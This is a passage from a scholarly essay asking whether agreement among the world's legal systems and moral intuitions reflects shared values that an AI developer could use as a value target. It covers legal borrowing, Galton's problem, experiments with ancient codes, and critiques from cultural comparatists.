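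Human nature also explains stable agreement much better than it explains change. It was the same in 2006 as in 1946, so it cannot on its own explain why the share of constitutions with women's rights rose from 35% to 91%. Something else must have changed, even if human nature affected how people responded to it.

### Borrowing and empire

A country often has a rule because its lawmakers copied it from another legal system. The legal historian Alan Watson, who popularized the term "legal transplant" in the 1970s, argued that borrowing is the main source of legal change. He thought that lawyers often borrow a foreign rule because it is available and prestigious, and that the rule can last for centuries in a society it doesn't particularly suit. If he is right, the presence of a rule in a country's code is weak evidence about what people there want.

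Chang finds evidence of borrowing throughout his family tree. Turkey modelled its 1926 civil code on the Swiss one, and both countries' property law now falls into the German group. Japanese scholars helped draft Cambodia's 2007 code, which falls into the Japanese group. Iraq and the United Arab Emirates were never French possessions, but their civil codes resemble French law.

Some countries had less choice about which rules they adopted. Napoleon's government forced the French civil code on Spain, although Spain later moved away from it. Britain gave many of its colonies ready-made bills of rights at independence, and Law and Versteeg trace much of the libertarian camp to them. Spain's former American colonies adopted French civil law voluntarily after independence. A yes-or-no survey records chosen and imposed rules in the same way, even though a chosen rule is at least some evidence that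 a country's lawmakers approved of it, while an imposed one mostly shows what the foreign power wanted.

Scholars have long disputed how much of today's law goes back to such events. In the late 1990s the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio López-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny sorted countries by "legal origin", meaning whether their legal systems derived from English common law or from French, German or Nordic civil law. They reported that common law countries protected investors better. The legal scholar Holger Spamann later checked the laws themselves and corrected errors in the economists' coding, and the connection disappeared. According to *Varieties of Legal Systems*, there is also a problem with the classification, since about 80% of the assignments of countries to legal origins are not self-evident and the economists give no evidence for them.

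Bradford and colleagues tested the connection again with more detailed data on property law and antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and price-fixing. In property law, pairs of countries with the same legal origin had an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.27 for other pairs. After the researchers allowed for distance, common borders and the peculiarities of individual countries, the gap was 0.09, enough to lift a pair from the middle of the ranking to about three quarters of the way up. In antitrust law, both averages were 0.43, so legal origin made almost no difference. The results held up fairly well when the researchers classified countries in other ways, including by colonial ruler.

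The likely reason is timing. Countries tend to adopt property law soon after they establish a modern legal system, often on the model of a colonial power. Most adopted antitrust law after 1990, when they could choose among existing models, and mainly followed the European Union and the United States. The EU also promoted its version through trade agreements and technical assistance. Spamann has observed that laws in some other fields still spread within the old legal families.

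Countries are more alike in antitrust law, which most of them have had for only a generation, than in property law, although the averages are not strictly comparable because the two sets of variables differ. If agreement directly measured shared values, people would be more united about merger review than about ownership, which is hard to believe. Laws drawn from a recent common source can agree more than laws shaped by a long history of similar needs.

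### A world culture that states imitate

Copying need not have a single source. Some sociologists argue that there is now a world culture, a widely shared model of what a proper modern state looks like, and that governments adopt its standards to win acceptance. Law and Versteeg include this among four possible reasons for constitutional convergence. The others are that countries learn from one another, compete for investors and skilled workers, and benefit from having a system compatible with many others.

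Governments sometimes care how their laws look abroad. Japan introduced a cabinet and a parliament in the late nineteenth century partly to gain the respect of the Western powers. More recently, members of Taiwan's Constitutional Court told researchers that Taiwan's international image was one factor in their decisions, although a fairly distant one.

The sociologists David John Frank, Bayliss Camp and Steven Boutcher looked for the effects of world culture in criminal laws on sex, a less likely place to find them. They recorded changes to these laws in 194 countries from 1945 to 2005. *Lingering seeds of the sexual revolution* (2011), a summary from the University of California, Irvine, gives the totals.

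| Area of law | Revisions | Main direction | Share in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adultery | 50 | Narrower | 68% |
| Sodomy | 102 | Narrower | 81% |
| Child sexual abuse | 140 | Broader | 85% |
| Rape | 123 | Broader | 98% |

Frank attributes all four trends to lawmakers caring more about individual consent and less about collective order, which led them to relax the rules on acts between consenting adults and extend the rules on acts without consent. Frank and Phillips (2013), in *Sex Laws and Sexuality Rights in Comparative and Global Perspectives*, connect this change to the Second World War, which in their view discredited models of society built on the nation and the family and strengthened those built on humankind and the individual. Law had long defined sexual offences by the relationship between the people involved. In many places, for example, a husband who forced his wife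 to have sex had not legally committed rape, but fewer and fewer jurisdictions keep that exception.

These findings are especially relevant to a value target because they are evidence of lawmakers' reasons as well as their rules. Lawmakers could broaden rape law for many reasons, but when they also narrow adultery law in the same decades, respect for consent explains both changes better than, say, a general wish to punish more or to punish less.

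But countries can change their laws in the same direction and still disagree. The figures count revisions rather than countries, and leave out every country that changed nothing. With only 50 revisions of adultery law, at least 144 of the 194 countries made none. Frank and Phillips note that Saudi Arabia could punish adultery with death while Turkey did not punish it at all. The totals also do not show why any particular government acted. It might have wanted to look modern to foreigners or given in to a women's movement at home.

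Evidence from constitutions also complicates the idea of a world culture. If that culture spread mainly through formal commitments, countries that ratified human rights treaties should have added the treaty rights to their constitutions. Versteeg, in *Law versus Norms*, examined 103 constitutional rights in 188 countries over 61 years and found that treaties had only a limited effect. Simple imitation of the strongest country doesn't explain the pattern either, since Law and Versteeg (2012), in *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution*, show that other countries have become less likely in recent decades to model their constitutions on the American one. World culture could still spread less formally, such as through foreign advisers and drafters who consult other countries' texts, but that explanation is harder to test.

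### Galton's problem

Because of all these forms of influence, countries that share a rule may not be independent cases. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in some 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute in London. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since some societies might have got their customs from the same source. Similarly, ten newspapers that print the same agency report give a reader only one source. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

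Statisticians have a simple way to estimate the damage. Suppose that *n* legal systems fall into equal clusters of *m* systems each, and that *r* is the correlation within clusters. For a given rule, *r* is 0 if systems in the same cluster are no more alike than systems in different clusters, and 1 if the systems in each cluster are all the same. The effective sample size, the number of independent systems that would provide as much information, is then

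*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If, hypothetically, 190 legal systems fell into 5 clusters of 38, with a correlation of 0.8 within each cluster, the effective sample size would be 190 / (1 + 37 × 0.8), or about 6. A survey of all 190 would then provide about as much information as a survey of 6 unrelated systems. At a correlation of 1, it would be equivalent to a survey of exactly 5, one for each cluster. Even at a correlation of 0.1, it would be equivalent to a survey of about 40.

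The real correlation differs by rule. For most property doctrines it may well be far below 0.8, because in Bradford and colleagues' data, countries with the same legal origin were only a little more alike than others. (Their figures of 0.34 and 0.27 can't go directly into the formula, because they compare two countries across many rules, whereas *r* compares many countries on a single rule.) For a rule that one colonial power imposed on all its possessions, the correlation might be close to 1.

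The result also depends on how a researcher draws the clusters. Chang says his method can sort jurisdictions into any number of groups, and he chose ten for convenience. When he repeated the sorting on random resamples of his data, the English group was very stable, but seven of the ten scored below 0.6, the usual threshold for calling a group stable. Real clusters are also very unequal in size. Of the 91 countries that Bradford and colleagues studied, 57 have French legal origins and 4 have Nordic ones.

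A more serious weakness is that the formula treats the clusters as independent. French and German law both draw heavily on Roman law, and since 1945 governments everywhere have had access to the same international models. Even 6 could therefore be too many in the invented example.

The formula also fails for the rules that matter most here, those that every system shares. Calculating *r* requires variation between systems, and there is none if all 190 have the same rule. Researchers then cannot tell from the data whether the systems inherited the rule from one source or each arrived at it independently. Settling this requires historical evidence about when each society adopted the rule and whom it was in contact with at the time.

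### Which findings survive?

Antitrust law is the weakest evidence of independent convergence. Most countries adopted it within a few decades and followed two well-known models, so their agreement is hardly more informative than the two models alone.

The constitutional core is slightly better evidence of independent agreement. Although 97% of constitutions protect freedom of religion, they represent far fewer than 188 separate judgments in its favour, because countries borrowed the idea of a written constitution from one another and many drafters worked from existing lists of rights. No item in the index appeared in more than 90% of constitutions in 1946, while nine did by 2006, and countries were in close contact throughout that period. Some of these rights may still reflect something that people everywhere want, but the surveys can't show this.

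The detailed doctrines of property law mostly follow descent and influence among legal systems. The general protection of owners against intruders is better evidence of independent convergence, because it appears in every branch of Chang's tree of legal systems. But those branches are less independent than they seem. South African law has a Roman-Dutch tradition as well as an English one, and even China's 2020 civil code has a largely German structure.

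Of the rules legal systems share, the ban on killing has the strongest claim to having been reached independently. It appears in every legal family and is much older than the contacts that could have spread it through modern codes. Sumerian and Chinese lawmakers punished murder long before either could have copied a European text. Countries have freely borrowed the grades of homicide and the wording of the defences, so similarities in those details are weaker evidence of independent agreement.

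Galton's problem doesn't change the fact that 97% of constitutions protect freedom of religion, but it weakens the inference that so many countries would have protected it on their own because of shared needs or a shared nature. It doesn't settle whether people in those countries value the protection now, since people can come to care deeply about a right that their grandparents' government copied from abroad. The origin of a rule therefore matters less if a developer only wants to know what people currently accept. But a rule's presence in a code is weak evidence of acceptance because, as Whitford pointed out about contract law, people who dislike a rule often work around it and leave it on the books.

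### Societies with little contact

Comparing societies that had little contact with one another would help show whether they reached a rule independently. If, for example, herders in East Africa, hunters in the Arctic and farmers in the highlands of New Guinea all punished unprovoked killing before outsiders reached them, borrowing, empire and world culture could not explain the similarity, though a tradition handed down from very remote common ancestors could. A dozen such cases might be better evidence of independent agreement than all 188 constitutions.

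Anthropologists have compiled samples of societies for this purpose. For the best known, the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample (1969), George Murdock and Douglas White chose 186 societies to be as independent of one another as possible.

Such evidence would still not show whether the rules come from common problems or common human nature, since either could lead unconnected societies to similar rules. One way to separate these explanations is to look at places where the problem is absent. If people who don't farm have no rules about owning fields, rules about fields probably answer a practical need. If people condemn an act even where it causes none of the usual trouble, a shared disposition becomes a more likely explanation.

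The records also have weaknesses. Anthropologists often arrived after missionaries, traders or colonial officials, so some "isolated" customs may already have been borrowed. Many of these societies had no courts or written rules, so researchers have to decide which customs count as law. Much of modern law can't be compared with these customs at all. For example, a band of thirty foragers has no police, so it has had no reason to forbid arbitrary arrest.

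## Do people in different cultures share the intuitions behind the law?

Surveys of legal texts reveal little about whether people want the rules they live under. Some psychologists study this more directly by asking people with no legal training how serious an offence is, then comparing the answers with what lawmakers decided. If people can roughly recreate a code they have never seen, they probably share some of the lawmakers' judgments. The proposal's third claim, that legal agreement reflects shared values, needs evidence of this kind.

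### Recreating the laws of Eshnunna

The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal scholar Carlton Patrick published the best-known of these experiments in 2020. Earlier studies had found that people rank crimes in roughly the same order as the law does. But Sznycer and Patrick point out in *Hammurabi in the genome* that the people and laws in those studies came from similar modern societies, so participants may simply have been familiar with the law. They therefore used the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old, and China's Tang Code, about 1,400 years old, with Pennsylvania's criminal code as a modern comparison.

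The University of Central Florida's *New Study Offers Clues to Origin of Laws* describes how people in the United States and India rated offences from one of the three codes without seeing the punishments. Some chose the fine each offence deserved, and others chose a prison sentence. The Eshnunna offences included biting out a man's eye, seizing a boat by fraud and failing to control an aggressive ox that then killed a slave.

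Offences that participants thought were more serious tended to carry heavier actual punishments. In The Conversation, Sznycer and Patrick call this match substantial but imperfect, and conclude that criminal laws come largely from gut feelings about justice that are part of human nature.

The match is impressive, but participants could do fairly well just by noticing that losing an eye is worse than losing a boat. Any society that punishes in proportion to harm would produce a similar ranking, whether its lawmakers acted on instinct or worked out what would deter offenders. The choice of codes was also narrow, because Sznycer and Patrick needed codes that punish many offences on a single scale. This ruled out damaged texts and codes that mix penalties such as exile and burning.

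### The killing of a blameless slave

One exception was the Tang offence of killing one's own slave who had done nothing wrong, which participants judged very serious but Tang lawmakers treated as fairly mild. The master faced one year of penal servitude, or could pay 20 *chin* (a unit of weight) of copper instead. Someone who beat another person to death in a fight faced strangulation or a fine of 120 *chin*.

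Sznycer and Patrick present this as an exception to a good overall match. Participants agreed with the Tang lawmakers, for example, that beating someone to death is worse than gambling. The researchers suggest that the human sense of justice combines universal principles with "open parameters" that each culture fills in.

That may be good psychology, but a developer looking for a value target cares at least as much about the parameter as the principle. Tang lawmakers could have fully agreed that killing a blameless person deserves severe punishment and still thought that a master's own slave hardly counted. Similarly, under the Laws of Eshnunna, an owner who knew his ox was dangerous owed 40 shekels of silver if it killed a free man, but only 15 if it killed a slave.

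A high correlation can easily hide an exception like this. Suppose two codes rank 20 offences in the same order, except that one code puts a certain killing second and the other puts it fifteenth. The usual measure of agreement between rankings is Spearman's correlation,

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of offences and *d* is the difference between an offence's two ranks. The killing moves 13 places, and the 13 offences it passes move one place each, so Σ*d*² is 169 + 13 = 182. The correlation is then 1 − 1,092/7,980, or about 0.86. Most researchers would call that strong agreement, even though one code leaves a whole class of people almost unprotected.

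People who share a rule against some wrong can therefore still disagree about how it ranks among other wrongs. Even if they rank it the same, they may disagree about how much punishment or compensation it deserves. They may also disagree about the rule's scope, such as whether it covers accidents, or about whom it protects. The Eshnunna and Tang results are evidence that people agree on how to rank wrongs, but the example of the slave shows that such agreement can reveal little about whom they think a rule protects.

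### The price of an eye

*Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions* (Wee, Sznycer and Krems, 2025) used a similar method to study compensation for injuries. It examined five codes that set payments for lost body parts: the seventh-century laws of King Æthelberht of Kent, the thirteenth-century Guta lag from the Swedish island of Gotland, and modern workers' compensation laws from Indiana, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Such payment lists are much older than any of these codes. *Ancient laws and modern minds agree on what body parts matter most*, by the same researchers, cites the Code of Ur-Nammu, written in Mesopotamia about 4,100 years ago. Under that code, a man owed 40 shekels for cutting off another man's nose and 2 for knocking out a tooth.

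The researchers recruited 614 people online in the United States and India. After excluding those who failed basic checks or had studied medicine or law at college, they analysed the answers of 509. Each person answered one of seven questions about more than 30 body parts and functions, without seeing the amounts in the legal codes. The questions included how hard it would be to get by without the part, how angry the participant would be with an acquaintance who recklessly caused its loss, and how much compensation the law should give a worker who lost it.

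The table gives the average correlation between these ratings and four of the codes.

| Code | Participants in the United States | Participants in India |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Guta lag | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Æthelberht | 0.82 | 0.77 |

For Indiana's law, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 among Americans and from 0.65 to 0.90 among Indians, depending on the question. The average correlation between the two countries' ratings was 0.86, and the average correlation among the five codes was 0.87. People even tended to agree about the relative value of the five fingers, although with only five items, many of those correlations could be due to chance.

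Wee and colleagues describe the result as ordinal agreement, or agreement on order. Correlations don't measure agreement on amount, so if one code paid ten times as much as another for every injury, the correlation between them would still be 1. The researchers also averaged the ratings for each body part before comparing them with the codes, so disagreements between individuals largely cancelled out. Participants in India agreed with one another noticeably less than participants in the United States did.

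It isn't clear that these intuitions are moral ones. Wee and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to value body parts in similar ways, but accept that people might instead learn these values from experience, just as they can come to agree on the relative value of cars or cleaning tools. People can learn from using their hands that a thumb is more useful than a little finger, but they can agree on this and still disagree about whether someone who cuts off a thumb owes the victim anything.

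Some legal systems have differed over who is wronged by an act of violence. Cai argues in *Absence of Talion and Tort Law in Early Imperial China (221BCE-9 CE)* that under the early Chinese empires, people who committed malicious violence paid fines to the government or did hard labour for it. Their victims received no compensation, and officials sometimes punished the victims too, if they regarded the loss as a loss to the empire. A Chinese official of that period and King Æthelberht might have ranked an eye and a tooth in the same order but disagreed about who had been wronged.

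### Does agreement survive a fuller description?

In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban argue that people agree closely on how to rank the seriousness of what they call core wrongs (physical aggression, taking property and deception in exchanges). They gave Americans 24 short descriptions of people, ranging from someone who takes another's umbrella by mistake to deliberate killers, and asked them to rank the descriptions by how much punishment each person deserved. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.95 in person and 0.88 in a second study online. Participants agreed much less about conduct outside the core, such as drug use and prostitution.

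Some evidence suggests that this agreement extends beyond the United States. *Is it good to cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) cites a 1976 study of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that reported a general consensus on both the ranking of offences and the appropriate amount of official punishment. The consensus on the amount of punishment goes further than the findings of the experiments with ancient codes.

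The legal scholars Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman reply in *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism* (2010) that agreement depends on how researchers describe the wrongs. A short description settles most of what people argue about in real cases, such as who owned the property, whether the killer was in danger or whether the other person consented. Once participants are told that a man took something that was not his and had no excuse, they have little to disagree about. Asking whether every country forbids murder raises the same problem.

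*They Saw a Protest* (2012), by Kahan, Hoffman, Braman and two colleagues, later tested how people judge facts that a description leaves open. About 200 Americans watched the same video of a demonstration. The researchers told half of them that the protesters were outside an abortion clinic, and the other half that they were outside a military recruitment centre, objecting to the ban on openly gay soldiers. Viewers were much more likely to think the protesters had blocked or threatened someone when the supposed cause conflicted with their own values.

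The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Robinson and Kurzban have good evidence that people rank core wrongs similarly when they accept the same facts. Braman and his colleagues are right that this agreement is of limited use when people dispute the facts. An AI system that had learned the shared ranking would still have to decide whether an event was a theft or a creditor taking back his own property, and people agree much less about how to make that decision.

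### What people think a law must be

People might also share ideas about what makes something a law. In a 1964 book, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who repeatedly fails to make law, for example by keeping his rules secret. Fuller derived eight procedural principles from such failures. Laws should be general, public, understandable, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey. They should not punish people for what was legal when they did it, and officials should enforce them as announced.

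In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues asked 3,054 people in 11 countries about these principles in 2021, using the local language in each. Participants chose one statement from each of eight opposing pairs. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to statements about what laws are like, such as "Some laws change very frequently" or "No laws change very frequently", and the others to statements about what laws could be like. The estimated probability of endorsing a principle was .54 for the first group and .81 for the second.

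These answers look contradictory, because if there are secret laws, then secret laws are possible. One explanation is that the second wording makes people think about what a true law requires, much as someone might say that a person who betrays you could not be a friend. Another is that people read "could" as "should". To test this, the researchers asked participants how they had understood the task. Among those who said they had not been thinking about right and wrong, the probabilities were still .50 and .78. This makes the second explanation less likely, although people may not notice when their moral views influence them.

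The difference appeared in every country but varied greatly in size. Hannikainen and colleagues measure it with odds, the probability of endorsing a principle divided by the probability of rejecting it. Overall, the odds were 3.74 times as high for what laws could be like as for what they are like. This ratio was below 1.60 in India and the United Kingdom and above 7.50 in Brazil and Poland.

Some of this variation may come from differences between the samples. The Netherlands had 722 participants and Cambodia had 100, half the target. The researchers recruited by word of mouth in some countries, through paid panels in others, and by offering students extra credit in Colombia. About a third of all participants had studied law or were studying it. All of them lived in modern states with legislation and courts, so these results can't show what people without such institutions think.

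The study belongs to experimental jurisprudence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) explains that this field often surveys laypeople's intuitions about legal concepts. The study measured people's concept of law, not the laws of their countries, which many participants thought broke Fuller's principles. Even the concept would not supply much of a value target, because these principles restrict the form of laws far more than their content. For example, a government could publish clear, stable and consistent rules that forbid people of one race to own land.

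### Lists of moral universals

Research on the content of people's intuitions has looked at moral values more broadly. In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed features he believed every society has, including moral ideas about reciprocity, generosity, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* regards his entries as hypotheses and points out that he gave no data for them, though people often treat the list as an established finding.

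Curry and his colleagues tested a shorter list. They argue that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and therefore predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, a sample designed to reduce Galton's problem. In 3,460 paragraphs they found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One anthropologist reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated.

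That 99.9% figure calls for some caution because the coding instructions counted the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, which made favourable results more likely. Most societies also lacked evidence on some of the seven values. Approval of respecting property appeared in 90% of societies, but approval of dividing disputed resources appeared in only 15%. Curry and colleagues reasonably attribute many of the gaps to anthropologists not recording the subject, since societies with longer records showed more of the values.

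In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers more than cooperation. He expects that someone who punched a stranger in the face would be in trouble anywhere in the world, yet none of the seven values is a general rule against violence. This gap matters for comparison with law because the ban on killing is the best candidate for a legal universal.

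The study reports an impression that societies share the seven values but rank them differently. For example, some seem to put family above the wider group while others do the reverse, and some insist on revenge where others would rather keep the peace. So people may agree fairly well about which of two crimes is worse, as in the experiments on crimes, and still disagree about what to do when two good things conflict.

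In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They used software to count words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, instead of having people read each paragraph. They again found most of the values in most societies. But a word count cannot distinguish praise for helping one's family from criticism of it, so they could not repeat the test in which 961 of 962 judgments were favourable. The software was also inaccurate. Among paragraphs that people had already coded, it identified 110 of the 138 that concerned family values but wrongly flagged 469 others.

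The larger collection contained more cases that looked like exceptions. One anthropologist wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and regard healers as their heroes. Another wrote that Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between values, in which bravery outweighs property. The cattle example could equally mean that the rule against stealing never applied to enemies.

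### How much does intention matter?

Cultures also differ in how far they excuse accidents. *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) compared eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, with two Western ones. Participants heard stories about wrongs such as theft and physical harm, which varied in whether the person had acted intentionally. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied greatly. Intention made a large difference to judgments in Los Angeles but very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

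Anthropologists have found similar differences in how societies respond to killing. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reviews reports of blood revenge, in which a victim's family may retaliate whether the killing was deliberate, accidental or even in self-defence. Modern criminal codes, by contrast, generally excuse self-defence and punish accidental killings much less severely, if at all. All these societies treat killing as grave and calling for a response, but they disagree about whether someone who kills an attacker is innocent or a legitimate target for revenge.

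People with such customs can still care about intention, though. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied responses to incest in Madagascar. People there expect it to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they also understand that an unwitting couple is less to blame. Astuti and Bloch argue that people are considering both the couple's guilt and the more troubling question of what incest would do to society. A survey that recorded only the custom would miss their judgment about blame.

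### Whose injuries count?

People also differ in how much they care about wrongs done to outsiders. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tend to condemn an act less if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it. If official approval makes an act seem less wrong, then in the experiments on modern law, people's intuitions may match their own country's law partly because the law shaped those intuitions. This can't explain the results for Eshnunna, because its kings have no authority over people today.

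Concern for strangers varies too. *Moral Universalism* reports surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries on how they would treat others, from those close to them to strangers. The answers varied widely between countries and within them. Two people might therefore agree that one should help someone in need but disagree about whether this includes a foreigner.

The definitions used in lists of universals can hide this sort of disagreement. The coding instructions that Curry and colleagues used for respecting property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that approved of robbing outsiders could still count as respecting property. They also noticed considerable variation in who could own what, and some people owned other people. In a society with slaves, respect for property would count against helping a slave escape.

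## What do cultural comparatists say functional comparison leaves out?

Researchers who record that a slave-owning society respects property find agreement only by ignoring who may own and who can be owned. Cultural comparatists see such omissions as more than coding errors, because they think a rule's meaning depends on the culture in which people use it. On their view, comparing only rules or results misses part of the law, quite possibly the part that has most to do with values.

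### How lawyers think

In the early 1990s many comparatists believed that English common law and the civil law of continental Europe were converging, because members of the European Community were adopting more of the same legislation. Pierre Legrand, the best-known cultural comparatist, disagreed. In *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging* (1996), he grants that the rules may be converging but argues that they are only the surface of a legal system. Underneath is what he calls a *mentalité*, the assumptions and attitudes that lawyers absorb from their community, mostly without noticing.

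For Legrand, a legal mentality is above all a view of what it means to know the law. Civil lawyers learn a system of concepts and fit each dispute into it, so France's highest civil court deals with the facts of a case in a few lines. English judges may describe the facts for pages, because English lawyers reason by analogy from one set of facts to another. Case names fit this pattern too. English lawyers cite the parties, which presents the case as a quarrel between two people, while French lawyers cite the court and the date, which presents the decision as a statement by the state.

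One of Legrand's contrasts bears directly on values. Civil lawyers start from a person's rights, whereas English lawyers start from a wrong. A mother in England who claims that somebody violated her parental rights cannot get damages on that basis alone. She must show that the facts fit a cause of action, a recognised ground for suing. Legrand concludes that the two traditions are irreducibly different ways of experiencing the world and will never converge.

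Two years later Parliament passed the Human Rights Act, which lets people rely on a list of rights in British courts. Legrand could answer that English judges would still interpret those rights as common lawyers. But if he can explain away any new similarity this way, it's hard to see what evidence would count against him. Zweigert's presumption of similarity had the same problem, since comparatists could use it to explain away any difference.

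Michaels replies to such critics that functionalists observe a legal system from outside and do not try to reproduce what its participants think. An outsider can notice things that participants overlook, such as the three rules about ownership that fit French and German results better than either country's doctrine. This is a good defence of functionalism as a way of explaining results. It is less help to someone looking for values, because an outside observer can establish that an innocent buyer keeps a painting, but not why people think she should.

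Legrand's evidence is limited in a different way, because it concerns lawyers. He says himself that English judges can speak only for an unrepresentative professional elite. *Romantic Common Law, Enlightened Civil Law* argues that, outside the law, the habits of mind typical of civil lawyers are common in England and those typical of common lawyers are widespread on the Continent. So English and French lawyers could disagree deeply about what a right is, while people in both countries agree that a careless driver should pay for the harm he causes.

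### The same words, a different rule

Legrand extended his argument to borrowed law in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), an attack on Alan Watson's view that rules move easily between countries. He argues that a rule consists of both its words and the meaning a community gives them. When a country borrows the words, its lawyers understand them differently because they bring a different education and history to them. The borrowed rule is therefore a different rule, and in his view only "a meaningless form of words" has crossed the border.

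His main example is *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people with a public law complaint against an official body must use a special procedure instead of an ordinary lawsuit. French law had long separated public from private disputes, but France also had judges who were both independent and expert in administration, and a procedure in which judges led the inquiry. England had neither, and its lawyers were soon arguing about which disputes were public and which were private.

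The example shows that a borrowed distinction can work badly without the institutions around it. It doesn't show that this always happens. When Legrand makes a similar claim about Roman, French and Prussian rules on sale, he admits that he doesn't yet have the empirical evidence for it. *O'Reilly* also counts slightly against him, because to explain how the English distinction differs from the French one, he has to compare them in terms that apply to both.

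Legrand also borrows the critic Walter Benjamin's remark that the German word *Brot* and the French word *pain* mean different things, although both translate as "bread". Watson answered that *pain* does not mean the same to a poor village housewife as to a wealthy Parisian businessman, and added that he had always accepted that a rule changes when it moves. By the same reasoning, if every difference in background produced a different rule, two French judges from different backgrounds could not apply the same rule. Legrand's argument therefore requires meanings that people share within a legal culture but never across its borders. Yet in his article on Europe he concedes that not everyone in a culture shares its mentality, and quotes the observation that differences within countries are often larger than differences between them.

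A more moderate version of the argument is easier to defend. Max Planck Law's *Do Legal Theories Travel Freely?* (2026) compares borrowing legal ideas to digestion, a metaphor from Brazilian modernism. Lawyers keep some of what they import and adapt it to local history and institutions. On this view, two countries with the same equality clause may have much in common, but nobody can tell how much from the clause alone.

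Legrand himself illustrates this moderate version when he warns that legal cultures can arrive at the same solution, such as the number 6, in different ways. Suppose one country adds 3 and 3, and another adds 2 and 4. An observer who sees only the total can't tell which numbers were added. If the first number in each sum then doubles, the totals become 9 and 8. In the same way, two legal systems that have agreed about every case so far, but for different reasons, can disagree about the next one.

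### Who writes the question?

Functionalists try to state a problem in terms that belong to no legal system. Frankenberg (1985), in *Critical Comparisons*, argues that the problem usually comes from the comparatist's own legal system. A functionalist typically starts dissatisfied with some part of the law at home, such as its treatment of defective products, and looks abroad for something better. The functionalist has therefore defined the problem in the home system's terms before the comparison begins.

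Frankenberg found the same habit in the textbooks of his day. One on comparative constitutional law covered six countries, but 62 of its 157 excerpts from court decisions came from the United States Supreme Court, and nine of its eleven chapters opened with that court's decisions. Another, presented as a study of law in "radically different cultures", compared how Botswana, China, Egypt and California dealt with four problems, including embezzlement and population planning. Its framework came from an article that compared only Western systems.

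Modern surveys are more careful, but they still have this difficulty. Even Chang's long list of questions about property leaned on the law of a few regions. If members of a community see themselves as caretakers of land that belongs equally to their ancestors and descendants, the question of whether an owner may sell land without the neighbours' consent doesn't apply to them. A yes-or-no survey would probably record this as a missing rule.

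Frankenberg still thinks comparison is possible. He rejects both the belief that a neutral reference point frees comparatists from their background and the belief that their background determines everything they see. He recommends "distancing", which means stepping back from one's own settled beliefs, and "differencing", which means looking for what does not fit one's categories and taking account of one's own part in choosing them. A developer could apply this by having lawyers from several traditions each write their own version of the questions, then checking whether the agreement holds across all versions.

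In *Decolonial Comparative Law*, the legal scholars Lena Salaymeh and Ralf Michaels (2022) say that earlier critics left several methodological problems unsolved, and they trace these problems to coloniality. For a talk announced in the Max Planck Institute for European Legal History's *Decolonial Comparative Law* (2020), they had defined this term as covering more than colonial rule and referring to a way of thinking, underlying modernity, that treats its own ideas as universal. They want comparatists to "delink" from coloniality and recognise pluriversality, roughly the view that there are many ways of understanding and ordering the world, none of which is the standard for the rest.

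If they are right, choosing better questions would not be enough, because the bias is partly in the concepts, such as "law" and "ownership", that comparatists use to write any question. The practical consequences are less clear. In a concept paper for the project, Michaels (2021) calls the ideas a preliminary basis for discussion and says it is too early for a manifesto.

Michaels's involvement is notable because he had rebuilt the functional method in 2006. He does not seem to have disowned that work, since *Derecho comparado*, a 2023 collection he edited with Daniel Bonilla Maldonado, includes his chapter on functionalism along with Legrand's article on transplants. In their introduction, the two editors describe comparative law as wholly Eurocentric until the late twentieth century, and they include cultural comparison in that criticism. Nineteenth-century comparatists treated each people's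 law as the product of an essentially unchanging culture, ranked the results with Christian Europe at the top, and helped to justify colonial rule by promising to help other peoples advance. An interest in culture evidently doesn't guarantee respect for difference, since comparatists who imagine cultures as separate and fixed can easily rank them.

### A husband's power to end a marriage

The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Decolonial Jurisprudence in Making* explains, for example, that classical Islamic law let a husband end his marriage by himself and without a court, by declaring *talaq*. A wife could seek *khula*, for which she usually gave up her dower (the payment her husband had promised her on marriage) and, in most classical schools, needed his agreement. She could also seek *faskh*, in which a judge dissolved the marriage for a recognised cause.

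Western courts have to decide whether to recognize a talaq when a couple moves or has ties to two countries. Some have recognized it on the functional ground that their own no-fault laws also allow divorce when one spouse objects.

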